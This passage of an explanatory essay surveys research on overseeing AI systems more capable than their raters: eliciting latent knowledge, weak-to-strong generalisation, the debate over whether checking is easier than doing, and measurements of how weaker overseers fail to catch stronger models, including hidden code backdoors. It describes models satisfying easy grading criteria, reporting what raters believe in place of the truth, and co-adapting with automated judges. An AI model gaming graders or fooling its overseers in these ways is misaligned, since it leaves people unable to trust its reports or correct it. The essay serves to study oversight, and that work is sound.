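Epoch's graders split the quality of a piece of work into separate requirements, but a model that met 65% of them hadn't necessarily done 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues suspect that models met the easier requirements. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Each of these pieces of work would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

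### Asking the model what it knows

If an agent has information that the rater lacks, the most direct remedy is to get the agent to report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this eliciting latent knowledge in a 2021 report. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The person watching the screen sees nothing wrong, although the AI may have detected the theft. They propose training a reporter, a program that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

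Straka and colleagues found a simple example of such knowledge in their Generals.io agent. They examined its 56 attention heads, which determine which inputs the network draws on, and one seemed to track the enemy base while it was still hidden. Over 2,048 games, after the armies had met but before the base came into view, this head focused on or next to the right patch of the map on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for random guesses.

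They could test this only because the simulator recorded where the base was. Most of the other heads had no clear meaning, and many seemed to change function when the situation changed. Straka and colleagues also caution that they haven't shown the agent uses this head to choose its moves.

The central objection is that a reporter could pass every test whether it reports what the agent knows or what a person watching the screen would believe. The two answers differ only where the person is wrong, and there the training labels are wrong too. A developer can respond by adding cases where investigators later established the truth, such as staged thefts. A reporter that gives the person's beliefs would fail on those cases, but one that gives the best investigators' beliefs would pass and still be wrong about a theft that no investigator could detect.

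### Learning from weaker supervisors

The last proposal, weak-to-strong generalisation, accepts that labels will contain mistakes. Developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, hoping that it will learn what the supervisor was trying to judge instead of copying the errors. The strong model supplies the knowledge the supervisor lacks, so the labels only have to indicate the task.

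To test whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 in 2023 on labels from a much smaller model. On language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4 to roughly the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. Results were much worse at predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, where the strong model usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and its own potential. Mallen and Belrose's study of labelling budgets also found that a small model's labels help a larger one only up to a point.

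Both studies used small AI models as supervisors, and their mistakes may differ from people's. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, a model that answers truthfully matches 800 labels, and no simple rule does better. If 150 of the mistakes come from one false belief, such as the belief that the corridor has no tunnel, a model that answers according to that belief matches 950 labels. Training then favours the second model, and a more capable model will be better at working out what the supervisor believes.

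One reply is that developers could test for this in areas where experts know the truth and novices share a misconception. They could train a strong model on the novices' labels and see whether it reproduces the misconception. If it didn't, that would be good evidence about misconceptions that experts have overcome, but weaker evidence about the ones they still have.

### Does checking stay easier than doing?

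All of these proposals assume that people can check work they couldn't have done. In 2022, OpenAI based its plan for automating alignment research on this assumption, arguing that such research is much easier to evaluate than to produce. The Riemann hypothesis supports it, since mathematicians and AI took 167 years to find a proof that a checker accepted in 28 minutes.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued the opposite in his 2022 essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Similarly, a buyer can inspect a product only for the defects they know about, while its maker may know of others.

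The two sides are partly talking about different things. Checking is easy when someone has written down exactly what counts as success and a reliable test exists. Deciding what should count as success can be as hard as the work itself, even in mathematics, judging by the 5,600 lines of definitions for a theorem about groups. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between rewards that come from an independent test, such as running code or winning a game, and rewards that come from a model's own confidence or from agreement between several of its answers. The second kind can go up while every answer contains the same mistake. Yang and colleagues warn that a model and its automated judge may also adapt to each other until scores no longer reflect performance by any outside standard.

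In 2025, Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which a weaker model tries to catch or outargue a stronger one. They measured the gap on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. At that gap, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which was finding a backdoor hidden in code. In all four games, the success rate fell further as the overseen model became stronger.
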